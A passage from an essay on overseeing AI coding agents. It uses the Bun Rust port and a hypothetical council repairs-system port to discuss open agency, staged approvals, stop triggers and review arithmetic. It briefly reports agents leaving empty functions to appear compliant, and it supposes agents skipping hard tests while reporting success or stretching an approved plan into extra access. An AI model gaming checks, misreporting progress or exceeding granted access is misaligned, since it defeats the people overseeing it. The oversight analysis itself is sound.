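Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests were a poor reason to trust the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he points out that the same tests had missed many bugs in the Zig version and asks why anyone should expect them to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code. By "unreviewed" he evidently means that no person had read all of it, since agents had. Kelley is a critic of Bun's management with a long-standing grievance, but his argument does not depend on that.

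He is right that a program can pass its tests and still have bugs. But passing does show that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases the tests cover, which was most of what Sumner wanted. The 19 faults were in cases the tests did not cover. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can complete a long task that has a strong automatic check, and weaker evidence about tasks without one.

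Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, similarly distinguish closed worlds, where a checker largely exists already, from open worlds, where people have to work out what counts as correct. Most of the council's decisions about its repairs system are of the second kind. For example, no existing test can determine how long a tenant should wait for a repair. Gergely also thinks anyone repeating Bun's port would need a very robust test suite, an engineer who knows the code well, and a willingness to spend money without knowing the outcome. The port cost about $165,000 at public prices.

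### Separating planning, evaluation and execution

Sumner used different agents to write and review because he thought an agent would favor accepting code it had written. For large tasks, Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes a broader separation that he calls an **open agency**. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that forms and carries out its own plans. People might be unable to inspect those plans.

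| Role | Open agency | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | Sumner |
| Proposing plans | Models produce several, and most are discarded | Sumner and Claude wrote one guide |
| Evaluating plans | Varied, independent evaluators | Reviewing agents and Sumner |
| Acting | Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules | Up to 64 agents |
| Monitoring | Varied, independent monitors | Reviewing agents, compiler, tests and Sumner |

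Drexler argues that this makes imperfect models safer to use. People can read a plan before anyone acts on it, and an error in a small step does less damage. He also suggests that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, which is close to Sumner's rule about long comments. For narrow tasks such as driving a car, he thinks a unitary agent may be efficient and cause no problems.

Drexler allows one very capable model to fill every role in the proposal. This is a weakness if copies of the model tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss an error 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same errors, they will miss 30 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Sumner's reviewers were all Claude, but their instructions and information differed from the writers', so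 the benefit of having two was probably somewhere in between.

Drexler's essay is an argument and includes no experiments. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with several components have become dominant, but their popularity does not show that they are safer.

### A staged approval for a similar port

A person could approve such a job in stages using the scheme below. It is an inference from the defense and PRINCE2 rules and from Sumner's experience, and nobody has tested it.

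Suppose the council wants agents to move its finished repairs system to a newer programming language. It first approves the goal of a new version that does everything the old one does and passes all its tests. It also approves exclusions, which bar the agents from adding features, changing or removing tests, sending data outside the council, or touching the live system. Council staff will make the final switch themselves.

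The job has five segments:

| Segment | Required result | Cost limit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules and trial | Translation rules and ten translated files | £2,000 | A copy of the code |
| 2. Translation | All files translated | £8,000 | The same |
| 3. Compilation | No compiler errors, empty functions or placeholders | £4,000 | The same, plus the compiler |
| 4. Tests | Every existing test passes | £5,000 | A test machine with invented tenants |
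| 5. Trial use | Housing staff find no unexplained differences in two weeks | £3,000 | A separate system with copied tenant records |

At first, only the first segment has detailed steps and permission to start. The other rows set limits on later work without authorizing it. While the agents finish one segment, they draft the steps for the next, and a council officer checks the draft against that segment's row before approving it. The council also keeps £3,000 outside the five limits for unforeseen work.

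Each segment's required result, tests, cost limit and access are frozen while it runs. As under the defense freeze, the agents can still reorder steps, retry failed ones and update their forecasts. The officer can tighten the rules at any time, as Sumner did when he banned certain commands.

The agents must stop and ask for a new approval if:

- the forecast cost of the segment exceeds its limit, as with a PRINCE2 tolerance;
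- they need access that the table does not give them, or want to do something they cannot undo;
- a required result, exclusion or test seems to need changing;
- they find necessary work that fits none of the segments;
- reviewers have rejected the same segment twice.

On the Bun port, the circular dependencies might have set off the fourth trigger. The empty functions should have set off the third, but only if someone noticed them, because the agents had apparently treated them as a way of following instructions. At the end of each segment, a program could search for empty functions and placeholder comments and give the officer a list.

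The council should also enforce as many limits as possible with software that the agents cannot change. Sumner stopped the harmful commands with an instruction, but some of Bun's tests could use up a whole machine's memory or disk, and for those he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He used the operating system to limit what each test could consume, though the machine still crashed several times.

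### What the reviews achieve

If each of the five segments has an 80 percent chance of being right and nobody checks them, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

Now suppose a reviewer checks each segment, passes all correct work and catches 90 percent of failures. The agents redo every rejected segment until the reviewer accepts it. Of every 100 attempts, 80 are right and pass, 18 are wrong and rejected, and 2 are wrong but pass. Then:

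- chance that an accepted segment is right = 80 ÷ 82 = 97.6 percent
- chance that all five are right = 0.976⁵ = 88 percent

The result depends heavily on the quality of the review:

| Failures caught | All five segments right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5.0 |
| 14% | 38% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 88% | 6.1 |
| 99% | 99% | 6.2 |

The second row uses roughly the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's study. Judging a whole segment is a different task from judging a command, so the row shows only that a careless reviewer adds very little.

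The calculation assumes independence in two ways. First, it assumes that a failure in one segment doesn't make a failure in another more likely. In a real port, one bad rule in the translation guide could spoil every later segment. If the segments always succeeded or failed together, all five would be right 80 percent of the time without any review, and checking the guide would be far more useful than checking the rest.

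Second, each new attempt must have the same 80 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Suppose instead that half of the failures come from segments that the agents can never do. The reviewer rejects a bad segment about nine times out of ten, so if the agents keep submitting it, a bad version eventually passes. The chance that all five segments are right then falls from 88 to 55 percent. This is why the agents stop after two rejections, so that a person can change the method or the goal.

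Suppose a single review at the end caught 90 percent of faulty systems, and the agents repeated the whole job after each rejection. The final system would be right 83 percent of the time, only slightly less often than with five reviews, but the agents would have to complete about 12.7 segments' worth of work on average, compared with 6.1. In this example, reviewing in stages mainly reduces repeated work. The saving would be smaller if the final review showed which segment was at fault.

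Staged reviews also cost money. The extra 1.1 attempts cost about £4,830, at an average of £4,400 a segment. The 6.1 reviews cost about £730 if each takes two hours of an officer's time at £60 an hour. The council would therefore pay about £5,560 to raise the chance of a correct system from 33 to 88 percent, which is worthwhile if a faulty system would cost more than about £10,000.

Two hours is not enough to read a segment of this size. Bun's port added about a million lines, which would take a person reading 500 lines an hour 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Sumner compared many files with their originals, but he relied mainly on the tests and on checking whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. A human approver of a large port has to rely on similar checks, so the 90 percent figure depends as much on the quality of the tests and reviewing agents as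 on the approver.

### Where the comparison with projects breaks down

Agents work much faster than project teams. Sumner's agents produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, and their first serious problem came within two minutes. A monthly variance report would be useless at that speed. Segments should end when the agents reach a result or a spending limit, and software has to monitor the limits continuously.

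A person may also be asleep when the agents need a decision. Gergely reports that Bun's agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, partly while Sumner slept. Idle agents cost little compared with a project team that draws salaries while it waits for approval, so the council can let them wait until morning. The window condition for planning ahead therefore matters less here than on a defense contract.

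Detailed planning also takes an agent little effort. Project managers leave distant work coarse partly to avoid rewriting plans, but an agent can rewrite a long plan in minutes. Later segments are still worth keeping short, but now because the officer has limited time to read them.

The number of decisions can easily exceed what people can handle. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a Bun user, counted 15,800 changes from the project's automated account in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner. One person would have had to review over 500 changes a day to keep up with the automated account. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 proposed changes still awaiting a decision. These figures don't show that anyone approved changes carelessly, but reviewers do tire, as the testers in Anthropic's study did after many requests.

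An approved plan may also give an agent more authority than the approver intended. An agent that reads "prepare the new system for use" might treat it as permission to copy the tenant records, change the council's network settings or contact the hosting company, since each could be a reasonable step toward the goal. The council's table is safer because it states the access allowed for each segment and does not authorise the agent to start the later ones.

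Finally, the same agent may write the plan, do the work and report on its progress. PRINCE2 has this problem with its project managers, but colleagues who watched the work can question a manager, and an agent may have no such colleagues. The council should measure progress with tests that existed before the job began, and run them itself, because an agent could skip the difficult tests and report that every test had passed. It should take spending figures from the supplier's bill.

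### The case for fewer approvals

Five approvals may be too many for a port like the council's. At the end of the second segment, all the files exist in the new language but none of the code runs. Sumner had the same experience after the translation phase, when "absolutely none of it worked yet". An officer asked to approve the result would have little evidence to judge it by, and would probably either approve it without understanding it or delay the work for no good reason.

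Sumner would have had more to check along the way if he had ported Bun in small working pieces. He decided against it because the old and new code would have needed temporary connections, which developers would later have had to remove. Dividing a task so that it can be checked more often can therefore add work.

Approval also matters less while the council can throw the work away. Sumner's agents worked on a separate copy of Bun, so until the merge, a failure would have wasted money and time without affecting users. He also kept the merge separate from the release. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable version on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge, which left time for people to try preview versions and report faults. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixes in the October 10 release, though many may be unrelated to the port.

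The council could reduce its approvals to two. The officer would approve the translation rules and trial files after the first segment, because a mistake there could spread to everything else. The second approval would come before the fifth segment, when the agents first get access to real tenants' records. Between the two approvals, the agents could move from one segment to the next automatically as long as they passed the checks and set off none of the triggers. If all three middle segments were worthless, the council would lose at most the £17,000 budgeted for them, and no tenant would notice.

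This would be a poor arrangement for work without a reliable automatic check. If the council asked agents to redesign how it decides which repairs are urgent, the most important choices might come in the middle segments, and a mistake could look like a reasonable policy. An officer would need to see those choices before the agents built software around them, even if that meant stopping the work more often.
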